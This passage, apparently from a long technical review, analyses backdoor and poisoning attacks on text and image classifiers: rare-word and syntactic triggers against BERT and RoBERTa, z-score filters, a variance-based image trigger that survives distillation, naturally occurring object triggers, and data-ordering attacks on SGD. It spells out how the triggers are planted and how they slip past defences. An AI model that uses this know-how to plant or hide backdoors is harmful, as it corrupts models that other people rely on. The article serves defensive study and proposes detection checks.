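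The "unpoisoned" column below gives the success rate on a network trained on clean data, which sometimes assigns the target label to altered text by mistake. This rate is a rough lower limit for any defence. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last is in percentage points.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Z-Seq | Unpoisoned | Change in clean accuracy with Z-Seq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
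| SST-2 | Rare words | 100.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | −0.5 |
| SST-2 | InsertSent | 100.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | +0.7 |
| SST-2 | Syntactic | 95.9 | 29.7 | 16.9 | +0.1 |
| OLID | Rare words | 99.9 | 32.8 | 32.6 | +0.4 |
| OLID | InsertSent | 100.0 | 37.1 | 38.5 | +0.1 |
| OLID | Syntactic | 99.9 | 59.3 | 59.0 | +0.6 |
| AG News | Rare words | 99.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| AG News | InsertSent | 99.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
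| AG News | Syntactic | 99.8 | 99.5 | 4.1 | −0.5 |
| QNLI | Rare words | 100.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | −0.8 |
| QNLI | InsertSent | 100.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 | +0.1 |
| QNLI | Syntactic | 99.1 | 19.1 | 3.9 | +0.2 |

Against inserted words and sentences, the filter brought the success rate down to about the level of an unpoisoned network. The Syntactic attack's 59.3% on OLID is also close to that level, since the unpoisoned network labels 59.0% of the rewritten tweets "not offensive", so the high rate doesn't show that the filter failed. He and colleagues suspect that the rewriting damages the original text. One of their examples turns a review praising a "charming and often affecting journey" into "when he's charming, he's charming".

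Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 points, and in most cases it rose slightly. But Z-Seq also removed many clean examples. On SST-2, it kept between 60% and 67% of the training set, whereas a perfect filter would have kept 80%. These datasets were evidently large enough to maintain accuracy without the missing examples, but a dataset of a few hundred examples might not be.

A filter's detection rate is a poor guide to the protection it gives, because a small remainder of poisoned examples can be enough for the attack to work. On AG News, Z-Seq caught about 93% of the Syntactic attack's examples. The other 7% made up roughly 2% of the filtered dataset, enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time. On SST-2, Z-Tree alone removed 99.5% of the InsertSent examples, leaving fewer than 70, yet the network trained on the remaining data still assigned the target label to every triggered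 input.

The attack's success rate also depends on the model. He et al. trained four networks on the same copy of QNLI, which had been poisoned with the Syntactic attack and then filtered. The attack succeeded 19.1% of the time on BERT-Base and 15.5% on BERT-Large, but 60.3% and 51.7% on the two sizes of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type with higher clean accuracy. On SST-2, the success rates for RoBERTa and BERT were similar, so the difference between models may depend on the dataset.

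### One score for both sides

A planted word works as a trigger because it predicts the label better than an ordinary word. The z-score measures the strength of the evidence for this link, so both the attacker and the defender can use it. At each step, BITE looks for the word with the highest possible score, and a defender who sorts the vocabulary by score will find the same words near the top. Yan and colleagues designed the altered sentences to look natural to a developer who reads some of the data, but they acknowledge that the attack may not stay hidden from one who inspects the word distribution.

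Inserted words can have very high z-scores, which helps explain why He and colleagues had such clear results against them. If half the examples have the target label, a word that occurs $N$ times, and only with that label, has a z-score of $\sqrt{N}$. Poisoning 20% of the larger SST-2 alters about 13,470 examples, so a new word in all of them would score about 116. Poisoning 5% of the smaller version alters 346 reviews, and a new word in all of them would score about 19. BITE's highest score in that smaller setting was 10.5. At that level, a planted word is harder to distinguish from words that naturally occur more often with one label.

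Suppose "brilliant" occurs in 100 reviews, 90 of them positive. With balanced labels, its z-score is 8, which is higher than the 5.4 of the planted word in the earlier example, and DeBITE would delete it. Counts alone cannot distinguish a word that expresses praise from one that somebody inserted into positive reviews.

Even words with no obvious sentiment can exceed the threshold in clean data. The original counts for "also" in SST-2, 67 positive and 27 negative, give a z-score of about 4 if the labels are balanced, so DeBITE would have deleted the word even without an attack. In a vocabulary of thousands of words, a few will also score above 3 by chance. Deleting useful words is a likely reason DeBITE loses about one point of clean accuracy.

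Gardner and colleagues take a stricter view of such words. As He and colleagues summarise it, a single simple feature should in theory be spread evenly across the labels, because a classifier that relies on it learns about the dataset and not about the task. This view has some merit, since even "brilliant" can appear in criticism, as in "not brilliant". Datasets that nobody has tampered with also contain misleading correlations. In collections of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence contradicts the other, words such as "nobody" and "never" occur so often in contradictions that models learn to answer "contradiction" whenever they see one. These words would work as natural triggers even though no attacker planted them. A high z-score is therefore a good reason to inspect a word, but poor evidence that an attacker put it there.

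He and colleagues set a very high threshold to reduce false alarms, but some remain. Z-Token discarded no clean SST-2 examples under the rare-word attack and 24.6% of them under InsertSent. The inserted sentence was "I watched this movie", and a filter that treats "movie" as suspicious will discard many clean film reviews. On the other three datasets, where the sentence was "no cross, no crown", Z-Token discarded between 0.3% and 5.5% of the clean examples.

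### Triggers made of style or sentence structure

Word counts can reveal a grammatical template even though it contains no fixed word, because the template affects which words a sentence uses. One that begins with a subordinate clause tends to bring in words such as "when" and "if", which then become more common with the target label. Z-Token missed only 1.2% of the Syntactic attack's examples on SST-2 and OLID and 0.5% on QNLI. On AG News it missed 25.9%. Adding Z-Tree reduced this to 7.2%, but the attack's success rate showed that this was still too many.

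How well counting works depends heavily on the choice of feature. When He and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the rare-word attack on SST-2 succeeded every time and the Syntactic attack 94.8% of the time. The rare-word result makes sense because the word is inserted at random positions, so its neighbours keep changing and no single pair becomes very common. Z-Tree also missed 67.4% of the rare-word attack's poisoned examples on SST-2. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore has to try several kinds of feature, and each one adds false alarms.

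Defences based on word counts sometimes worked where those that examine a trained network's internal representations failed, but neither kind was reliable across datasets. At a poisoning rate of 1% on QNLI, the Syntactic attack succeeded 87.1% of the time without a defence. Z-Token reduced this to 4.4%, while clustering the representations left it at 87.0% and DAN, which compares them with those of known clean examples, left it at 83.8%. Z-Token was less effective on SST-2 at the same poisoning rate, where it left the success rate at 38.2%. DAN was much better than Z-Seq on AG News, where it cut the Syntactic attack's success rate to 5.8%, but it had almost no effect on the same attack on SST-2.

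Another approach is to look for triggers in the inputs to a finished model rather than in its training data. RAP and STRIP change some of the words in an input and observe how the prediction changes. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) tested them on SST-2 against five versions of the Syntactic attack, which uses grammatical triggers. RAP found at most 9% of the triggered inputs and STRIP at most 1%. They also did badly against simpler triggers. RAP found 2.9% of the inputs with inserted rare words and none of those with an inserted sentence, while STRIP found 13.6% and 25.9%.

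The evidence on style triggers is more limited. DeBITE lowered the Style attack's success rate by only 3.6 points, even though biblical language has its own vocabulary and should leave some trace in the word counts. Yan and colleagues point out that the words associated with a style are scattered through a sentence, which makes them harder for most defences to find. Style triggers are missing from the tests by He and colleagues, who tried to reproduce one such attack, but its code was not public and its creators did not reply.

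### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use much the same triggers and models. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) proposes a defence in which a large language model generates possible triggers. It tests the defence against four attacks on BERT-Base, which use a rare word, an inserted sentence, the Bible style and a grammatical template as triggers. The evidence on these triggers therefore comes largely from small classifiers, and it may not carry over to the much larger language models now used for many of the same tasks.

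The most useful new test of the word-count filter is by Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*. The team includes Xuanli He, the lead author of the filter paper, so the test is not fully independent. They applied the filter to RoBERTa-large on SST-2 at a poisoning rate of 20%, and added an attack called LWS that replaces words with synonyms. The success rates were as follows, in per cent:

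| Attack | No defence | Word-count filter | Unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| InsertSent | 100.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Syntactic | 96.5 | 35.7 | 16.5 |
| LWS | 98.0 | 97.3 | 12.8 |

Average clean accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.6%. The first three rows closely match the 2023 results, which supports the earlier findings that the filter works well against inserted text and partly against the grammatical template. The filter achieved almost nothing against the synonym substitutions of LWS. A likely explanation is that LWS does not produce the extreme outliers that the filter detects. He and colleagues did not test their filter on BITE, which also replaces ordinary words with other plausible ones. The LWS result suggests that the filter would perform poorly there too, though the two attacks choose their words differently and LWS also changes labels.

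Li and colleagues propose a defence for people who download a finished model and never see its training data. It builds a new network from parts of two or more networks with the same architecture. They reason that a backdoor depends on several parts of a network working together, and that two networks are unlikely to have learned it in the same places. The defender needs only 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose among the possible combinations. When they combined a network that had an LWS backdoor with one that had a rare-word backdoor, the attack success rates fell to 39.0% for LWS and 41.7% for the rare words. This is much better than the word-count filter against LWS, but much worse against the rare words.

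## Image variance as a trigger

Like word counts in text, an image's numerical properties can be correlated with a label. An attack published in 2023 as RSBA, and renamed INK in a 2024 revision, uses the variance of an image's pixel values, which is roughly its contrast, as the trigger. The attacker arranges the training data so that images with unusually high variance carry the target label. A network trained on those data learns to give that label to high-variance images, and the attacker can activate the backdoor by raising the contrast of any image. The paper's main claim is that this backdoor survives distillation on trusted data, which removes most other backdoors.

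### How the attack uses variance

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and variance measures how far those numbers spread around their average. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and mean $\bar{p}$,

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), four pixels with the values 100, 120, 130 and 150 have a mean of 125 and a variance of 325. Four pixels with the values 0, 50, 200 and 250 have the same mean, but their variance is 10,625. Variance only roughly matches what people call contrast, because it doesn't depend on where the pixels are. For example, a fine black-and-white checkerboard has the same variance as an image whose left half is black and right half is white.

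Variance is probably easy for networks to learn, because their early filters respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. If every pixel's distance from the mean doubles, those differences double, and so do the responses. Information about contrast is therefore available from the first layer onwards.

In the clean-image version, the attacker is a dishonest labeller who gives the target label to the pictures with the highest variance, without altering them. High variance is then a natural trigger, like the cloudy skies in the earlier example, but no person needs to look for it because a few lines of code can rank a whole dataset by variance.

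In the clean-label version, the attacker supplies the pictures and every label stays correct. The attacker raises the variance of some pictures in the target class and lowers the variance of high-variance pictures in the other classes, so that high variance coincides with the target label. The attacker also perturbs the target-class pictures to make them harder to recognise from their ordinary features, which offsets the usual weakness of clean-label attacks. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* traces this use of perturbations to the first clean-label attack, from 2019.

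### Results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

The INK team ran its main tests on PreActResNet18, an image-recognition network from 2016. One dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, with "airplane" as the target label. The other was GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs. The clean-image version gave these results, in per cent:

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 success rate | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | GTSRB success rate | GTSRB clean accuracy |
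|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.10 | – | 96.20 |
| 0.5% | 99.82 | 85.69 | 64.11 | 96.24 |
| 1% | 99.70 | 84.73 | 96.23 | 96.02 |
| 2% | 99.83 | 83.95 | 98.98 | 93.92 |

In the team's later tests, the attacker mislabels 1% of the training pictures, or 500 for CIFAR-10. Half that rate was enough on CIFAR-10 but not on GTSRB.

For the clean-label version, the team altered 245 airplane pictures and 1,745 pictures of other things, about 4% of CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 98.8% of the time, and clean accuracy was 85.6%. The team used a PreActResNet18 to prepare the pictures but also trained four other networks on them, where the attack succeeded 96.9% to 99.5% of the time. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which network the victim will use. The team cites two older clean-label methods whose success rates stay below 30% and 55% without that knowledge.

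Two standard defences failed to stop the attack. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that sends any picture to one class, gave the backdoored network a score below its alarm threshold. The INK team attributes this to the lack of a fixed pattern, since raising the contrast changes each picture differently. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that may carry the backdoor, left the attack's success rate high throughout the pruning. A person looking at the triggered pictures might do better than either defence, because the change in contrast is visible. The team lists better visual concealment as future work.

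### Noise and image distortion

Some defences distort each image before it reaches the network, to try to break the trigger. INK tests added noise and six operations from DeepSweep, an earlier defence framework based on image augmentation. For comparison, it includes the attacks WaNet, which warps images slightly, and LIRA, which adds a nearly invisible learned pattern.

The clean-image attack's success rate never fell below 96.8%, and the clean-label version's never fell below 93.8%. WaNet's dropped to between 40% and 62% in five of the seven tests. LIRA withstood all six DeepSweep operations, but noise cut its success rate to 13.5%. WaNet, LIRA and the clean-image attack all scored 100% under one DeepSweep operation. Under another, LIRA scored 99.0% and the other two scored 100%. These two tests are hard to interpret because the distortion itself may have pushed pictures towards the target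 class.

The team also offers a proof that the trigger is robust, but the proof assumes that an image's pixels are independent and normally distributed. Real pixels are not independent, since neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky, for example, are almost identical. They are not normally distributed either, since their values cannot go below 0 or above 255.

This matters because the attack depends on natural differences in variance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 in three colours). Suppose that every image drew its values independently from one normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The variances of the images would then have a standard deviation of

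$$\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}} = \sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{3071}} \approx 0.026\,\sigma^2$$

Under the proof's assumption, nearly all images would be within 8% of the same variance, so few would stand out. Real images differ more in variance because they have structure that the assumption ignores, such as a dark bird against a bright sky. The evidence for robustness therefore comes more from the experiments than from the proof.

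The 2023 and 2024 versions give different arguments about noise, but its basic effect is easy to calculate. Noise that is independent of the picture and has variance $\tau^2$ raises the picture's variance from $V$ to about $V + \tau^2$. This holds even if the pixels aren't normally distributed, although it breaks down where values hit 0 or 255. Noise therefore keeps a triggered picture's variance high, which fits the measured success rate of 99.3%. But it also raises the variance of ordinary pictures, some of which may then activate the backdoor by accident, so a full test would count those too. Blurring should lower the variance because it averages neighbouring pixels, and a strong enough blur should disable the trigger.

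Distortion also lowers the network's accuracy on clean images. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, applied four kinds of distortion to test images for a different clean-image attack. The attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time, while clean accuracy fell by more than 10 points in every case.

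### Why trusted data can pass the backdoor on

Distillation looks like a good way to clean a suspect network, with that network as the teacher and only trusted images for the new student. A common form of the student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, D\big(T(x), S(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(y, S(x)\big)$$

where $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the outputs of the teacher and the student for image $x$, $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\ell$ measures the student's error against the true label $y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher counts relative to the label.

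With a yellow-square backdoor, none of the trusted images contains a yellow square, so the teacher never produces the bad behaviour for the student to copy. But trusted data do contain high-variance images, which can activate a variance backdoor. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 trusted images are above the variance level at which the teacher's backdoor activates, and 450 of them are not airplanes. The teacher classifies those 450 images as airplanes anyway, and the student learns from its outputs. Distillation then repeats the original clean-image attack, with the teacher supplying the wrong labels.

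The INK team tested four settings on CIFAR-10, always with PreActResNet18 as the teacher. The success rates on the student were as follows, in per cent:

| Setting | Clean-image | Clean-label (2023) | Clean-label (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network and dataset | 99.5 | 28.4 | 94.3 |
| Student is GoogLeNet, a different network | 99.9 | 30.4 | 95.1 |
| Trusted images come from CINIC-10, a related dataset | 99.2 | 81.8 | 98.8 |
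| Trusted images include no airplanes | 99.0 | 11.7 | 97.1 |

For comparison, WaNet, LIRA and two other attacks succeeded on at most 3.5% of triggered images in any of these settings.

The clean-image results are strong, and the last row is the most striking. That student never saw an airplane, so it must have learned to answer "airplane" from the teacher rather than from true labels. Much of this probably came from the teacher's mistakes on high-variance pictures of other things.

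By contrast, the clean-label version's success rate in the 2023 results fell from 98.8% on the teacher to between 12% and 82% on the students. The lowest figure is close to the 10% that random guessing among ten classes would give, so the backdoor may not have survived in that case. The drop is probably because this teacher learned its rule from edited pictures. If ordinary pictures seldom have both the raised variance and the traces of the perturbation, few trusted images would activate the rule. CINIC-10 is larger and more varied, which may be why the backdoor survived better there.

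The 2024 revision reports clean-label rates of 94% to 99% for the same four settings. Apart from rounding, the clean-image figures and the clean-label teacher's success rate are unchanged. A change in how the team prepared the images or trained the students could explain the difference, but the two sets of results are too far apart to support a firm conclusion about the clean-label version.

The 2024 abstract reports a success rate of over 98% after distillation, which applies to the clean-image version on CIFAR-10. Only one of the four revised clean-label figures is that high, and on GTSRB the clean-image version's success rate fell to 85.3% when teacher and student had the same architecture.

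### Later tests of distillation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, found the same split between artificial and natural triggers on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied dataset. They gave the target label to clean pictures that already had something in common. In one version this was a similar small patch in a corner, and in the other a similar coarse pattern of light and colour across the whole picture. They then distilled a ResNet50 teacher into a smaller ResNet18 student on clean data:

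| Trigger | Success rate on teacher (%) | Success rate on student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (inserted patch) | 99.11 | 0.11 |
| Refool (reflection) | 97.73 | 0.80 |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.98 | 0.09 |
| Blend (faint overlaid image) | 99.89 | 0.10 |
| Natural corner patch | 99.95 | 96.23 |
| Natural coarse pattern | 100.00 | 96.65 |

Lee and colleagues also identified the internal channels that contributed most to the target label on triggered images, then measured how much those channels contributed on 20,000 clean images. The channels for the four artificial triggers ranked in about the bottom fifth of all channels, while those for the natural triggers mostly ranked much higher. This supports the INK team's explanation, since a student can copy only what the teacher does on the images the student is shown.

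True labels can weaken the transfer. When Lee and colleagues reduced the teacher's weight $\alpha$ from 0.7 to 0.5 in a smaller pair of networks, the corner patch's success rate on the student fell from 94.8% to 52.5%. The coarse pattern's success rate fell by only about four points, so a defender could not rely on lowering $\alpha$.

One of their results conflicts with INK's. When the trusted data consisted of 50 ImageNet classes including the target, the two backdoors succeeded on the student 94.7% and almost 100% of the time. With 50 classes that left out the target, both rates were zero, but INK's student trained without airplanes had a rate of 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that removing the target class removed the images that carry the rule. This is puzzling, because they had relabelled pictures with the pattern from other classes, and some of the 50 classes should have included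 such pictures. The student's design may matter more. If it had outputs only for its own 50 classes, it could not have given the target label, whereas INK's student must have kept an output for the missing class and could still learn to use it.

Rare triggers also fail to pass through clean data in language models. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) distilled several backdoored language models into a clean Llama 2 Chat model using Alpaca, a public set of instructions. When triggered, the teachers showed the backdoored behaviour about 20% of the time and the students less than 6%. The paper also constructs triggers that do survive distillation, so clean text, like clean images, does not guarantee that a backdoor will not transfer.

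Distillation is also unsafe with a clean teacher if the data are poisoned. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) added images that contained a trigger and were altered so that a clean teacher classified them as the target label. The student learned the backdoor from these misclassifications. Defenders who use distillation therefore need to trust both the data and the teacher, so the method is of limited use for cleaning a suspect teacher.

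### What the backdoor should cost in clean accuracy

A natural trigger has a drawback for the attacker because it also occurs in ordinary test images. If the network has learned the rule, it will misclassify the high-variance ones. Gu and colleagues' yellow square did not have this problem because no ordinary test image contained one.

The expected cost is easy to estimate for CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 1% of test pictures should be above the same level of variance. If a tenth of them are airplanes, the rule gives those the right label. An unpoisoned network would have classified about 86% of the others correctly. The loss should therefore be about

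$$1\% \times 0.9 \times 0.86 \approx 0.8 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation gives a loss of 0.4 points at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 1.5 points at 2%. The measured losses were 0.4 points at 0.5%, 1.4 at 1% and 2.2 at 2%. They rise with the poisoning rate, as expected, and ordinary variation between training runs could explain the excess of about 0.6 points at the two higher rates. On GTSRB, the measured loss at a 1% rate was only 0.2 points, compared with an estimate of a little under one point.

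The loss can be lower than the estimate because the network need not learn the attacker's exact cut-off. It may respond only to variance well above that level, which an edited picture can reach but most natural ones don't. As Xu and colleagues point out, the loss depends on the rule the network learns and need not equal the poisoning rate. Lee and colleagues' coarse pattern is an extreme case. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it succeeded 99.7% of the time on ResNet18, and clean accuracy was 69.77%, compared with 69.76% without the attack.

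An average over all test pictures also hides where the errors are. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so the top 1% by variance is 100 pictures. If a network labels 95 of them as airplanes when only 10 are, its overall accuracy drops by less than one point, but its accuracy on that group is at most 15%. Anyone who breaks down the errors by variance would see this immediately.

The breakdown works only if the test labels are trustworthy. If the dishonest labeller also labelled the test pictures, the high-variance ones would have the target label too. The backdoored network's predictions would match those labels, and its measured accuracy might even go up.

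### Checking labels against variance

The training data give the clean-image attack away even more clearly. The following numbers are an illustration, not an experimental result. Suppose that a dataset has 50,000 images and ten equally common labels. A defender sorts the images by variance and looks at the labels of the top 500. If variance had no connection to the label, about 50 of them should be airplanes. If all 500 are labelled "airplane", the z-score from the section on word counts gives

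$$z = \frac{1 - 0.1}{\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 500}} \approx 67$$

This score is far above what chance could produce and about six times the highest score that BITE's planted words reached on film reviews. Sorting the images takes seconds and needs no trained network.

Some skew would be natural, because certain subjects tend to appear against bright backgrounds or in strong light. A clean dataset in which one class supplied 150 of the top 500 images would score about 15. The score alone therefore does not prove an attack, just as "brilliant" in film reviews does not. With images, however, the next step is simply to look at them. Around 450 of the top 500 would show birds, trucks or frogs labeled "airplane". A reviewer who checked 100 images at random from the whole dataset would expect to find only one such error, but would find about 90 in the 100 images with the highest variance.

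The clean-label version has no wrong labels to find, but it also leaves a skew. If the 245 altered airplanes were the 245 highest-variance images in CIFAR-10, the z-score would be about 47. The other nine classes would also be missing the high-variance images they should normally have, and a chart of variance for each class would show this.

A simple precaution may also work against this particular trigger. A developer can rescale each image separately to the same variance, both before training and before use. This removes the differences in variance that the attack relies on. The common practice of rescaling all images by the same amount does not help, because high-variance images still have higher variance than the rest. Even separate rescaling might leave other traces of strong contrast, such as large areas of pure black and white.

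### The reply that other statistics would do

INK argues that discarding images with extreme values of common statistics may not stop the attack, because variance is only one example of a statistic an attacker could use. Another is a property of the image's frequencies, meaning how much of it consists of broad shapes and how much of fine detail. The statistic could also depend on only a few places in the picture, or combine several measurements. A defender who doesn't know which statistic the attacker chose would not know how to sort the images.

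For networks trained on images that had not been rescaled, the team tested one alternative to variance, a statistic similar to the coefficient of variation (the spread of the pixel values relative to their mean). On CIFAR-10, the clean-image version of the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time and the clean-label version 89.5%, with clean accuracy within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned network's. This is modest support, because the new statistic is closely related to variance and a contrast check might well detect both.

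Lee and colleagues' results are better evidence for the reply. Their coarse pattern is a property of the image's frequencies and their corner patch depends on one small area, so they match the first two suggestions. Both worked on ImageNet. There is no particular reason to expect that sorting by overall variance would bring either group of relabelled pictures to the top.

Not every statistic works as well as variance. Xu and colleagues relabelled the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 images and used a generative network to darken the test images. This attack succeeded only 42.9% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, its success rate was 11.4%, compared with 99.8% for variance. They caution that this was a single hand-picked trigger and that others may do better. Brightness is as easy to calculate as variance, so the difference must lie in how readily the network learns the feature or how closely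 the edited images resemble the relabelled ones.

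## Triggers found without inserting a pattern

Relabelling high-contrast pictures works because the trigger is already in the data. Contrast is one of many natural triggers, and an everyday object can be one too if it appears in enough pictures. Some researchers have also kept the original labels. One team changed only which clean examples the model was trained on and when, and two other teams found triggers for models that no one had tampered with during training.

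### Everyday objects as triggers

Sunglasses can be a more practical trigger than a pattern of pixels, because an attacker can wear them in front of a camera and needs no access to the image file. Datasets for studying such physical triggers are slow to make. One earlier dataset of about 3,000 photographs took months, because every poisoned picture had to show the trigger next to another object. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, looked for suitable pictures in public datasets instead. For example, if every picture of a table with a pencil on it gets the label "chair", a model may learn that a pencil means "chair". This is a clean-image attack, like Lee and colleagues' corner patches.

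The team searched two image collections, Open Images and ImageNet. Open Images has about 1.7 million photographs, each with labels for the objects in it. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, so the team used a separate tool to list the other objects.

They built a graph from these lists, with a point for each kind of object. A line joins two points if the objects appear in the same picture, and its weight is the number of such pictures. A useful trigger must appear with many other kinds of object, and often enough with each to supply training examples, so its point must have many heavy lines. The team ranked the points by four standard measures of centrality, which is how well connected a point is to the rest of the graph.

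The next step is to choose which objects to mislabel. The method looks for a large group of objects that each appear with the trigger but seldom with one another. Suppose the trigger is jeans, and guitars and skateboards both appear with jeans. If guitars and skateboards also appeared together in many pictures, the relabelled pictures would link skateboards as well as jeans to the target label, and the model might learn the wrong cue. Finding the largest group of this kind is impractical on a big graph, so the team used an approximation.

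They discarded triggers such as "man" and "human hand", which would appear in pictures by chance and activate the backdoor. The remaining candidates included wheels, chairs and jeans in Open Images, and doormats and chain-link fences in ImageNet. Some of these would still often activate the backdoor by accident, since people wear jeans in many photographs.

The team trained networks on the Open Images data at a poisoning rate of 20%. The table gives averages for three triggers, in per cent, and adds the hand-made dataset from the earlier study at the same poisoning rate:

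| Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open Images, no backdoor | 79 | 0 |
| Open Images, overlapping objects allowed | 58 | 63 |
| Open Images, overlapping objects removed | 72 | 68 |
| Hand-made dataset | 89 | 84 |

Removing the overlaps clearly helped, but the abstract's claim that the resulting models are "behaviorally equivalent" to those trained on hand-made data is hard to reconcile with gaps of 16 and 17 points. The hand-made dataset had only nine classes of simple household objects, and its trigger was a bright sticker that always looked the same, while jeans vary much more. The lower scores may therefore come from harder pictures and not from the method, but even then the experiment wouldn't establish equivalence.

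The backdoor also lowered clean accuracy by 7 points, ten times the loss from Gu and colleagues' yellow square. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might well question the drop.

Wenger and colleagues tested five defences on models from six of their datasets. Neural Cleanse identified the right target label in 16% of the models. STRIP flagged 4% of the poisoned pictures, and activation clustering, which groups pictures by their internal representations, flagged about 10%. Spectral signatures, which looks for outliers in those representations, flagged 65%. Yet removing the flagged pictures and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average. SentiNet, which maps the parts of a picture that most influence the prediction, picked out the trigger in 57% of the poisoned pictures.

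None of these defences uses the simplest evidence, which is the link between the object and the label. As an illustration, suppose that a dataset has ten classes with 250 ordinary pictures each, plus 625 pictures with jeans that all have the target label. The target label then covers 875 of the 3,125 pictures, or 28%. If no other picture contains jeans, the z-score for jeans is

$$z = \frac{1-0.28}{\sqrt{0.28 \times 0.72 / 625}} \approx 40$$

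To calculate this, a defender needs a list of the objects in each picture, the same list the attacker needed to find the trigger. Because one picture in five has an obviously wrong label, a defender who checked even a small random sample would notice a problem.

### Clean data in a biased sequence

An attacker who controls neither the pictures nor the labels may still control the order in which the model sees them. Training software reads a dataset in small batches, normally in random order. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who changes this order without altering the dataset, for instance from within the storage system or the code that picks the batches.

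The attack exploits stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. After each batch, SGD adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ a little:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla \hat{L}(X_k, \theta_k)$$

Here $X_k$ is the batch and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla \hat{L}$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the update moves the parameters the opposite way. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients. Only this average affects the update, and very different batches can have nearly the same average.

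Suppose a model has two parameters, and a batch of pictures with a trigger and the target label would have the gradient (3, −1). Two clean pictures with the gradients (5, −3) and (1, 1) have the same average gradient, so training on them moves the model towards the backdoor just as that batch would, even though neither picture contains the trigger.

Real networks have far too many parameters for exact matches. The attacker instead calculates the gradient of a triggered batch $\hat{X}$ that the model never receives, draws random batches of clean data, and supplies the batch $X_i$ that comes closest:

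$$\min_{X_i} \left\| \nabla \hat{L}(\hat{X}, \theta_k) - \nabla \hat{L}(X_i, \theta_k) \right\|$$

Every picture and label in this batch is genuine. The statistical bias comes from selecting examples that happen to push the parameters the way the trigger would.

Although the paper's title refers to ordering, the backdoor attack does more than reorder the data. It uses what Shumailov and colleagues call batch replacement, in which some examples can repeat and others may never appear. This gives the attacker a much more direct influence. If two batches have the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the starting parameters, training on the first and then the second changes the parameters by approximately

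$$-\eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

where $H_2$ describes how the second gradient changes as the parameters move. Swapping the two batches affects only the last term, which is small when $\eta$ is small. Choosing different batches changes the sum $g_1 + g_2$ itself.

The order of the training data alone can still do a lot of damage, because small terms add up over many batches. Shumailov and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images by how badly a second model classified them and rearranged the batches accordingly. This reduced a network that would normally have reached about 90% accuracy to random guessing. Keeping each batch intact and changing only the order of the batches lowered accuracy by 11 or 12 points. These attacks need no trigger, so they are not backdoors.

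For the backdoor tests, the team trained a network called VGG16 normally on CIFAR-10, then supplied a few selected batches. They tried two triggers, a flag-like pattern over the whole picture and a set of nine white lines at the top. Some attackers could read the model's parameters, while others had to estimate the gradients from a substitute model that they trained alongside it. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

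| Trigger | Can the attacker read the model? | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern | Yes | 91.0 | 77.1 | 69.5 |
| Flag-like pattern | No | 56.3 | 48.8 | 68.1 |
| Nine white lines | Yes | 33.9 | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Nine white lines | No | 17.6 | 16.6 | 16.2 |

Ordinary training gave about 10%, the level of chance, and ordinary poisoning with triggered images gave more than 99%.

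The paper's introduction reports 91% for an attacker who can read the model and 68% for one who can't, but these figures come from different batch sizes. With batches of 32, the second attacker reached only 56%, whereas with batches of 128 the two did almost equally well. Results for the flag-like pattern also depended heavily on the target label, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points across labels. The white lines did little better than chance when the attacker couldn't read the model. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that the method can perform "on a par" with inserted triggers, but this is roughly true of only one combination in the table.

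Clean accuracy would not have revealed the attack, since it was 78.5% in the most successful setting, compared with 79.6% after ordinary training. The triggers are conspicuous, however, because each affects about 30% of the picture.

The dataset is clean here, so counting words, sorting images by contrast and checking labels would all find nothing. A developer could instead log each example as it enters the model and check that it appears exactly once in every pass through the data. This should expose batch replacement, but not an attack that only changes the order. To catch that, the developer could generate the order from a recorded random seed and compare it with the log. Shumailov and colleagues likewise recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from. The check has to run after the last component an attacker might control, or the log may be false.

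### Weaknesses in legitimate models

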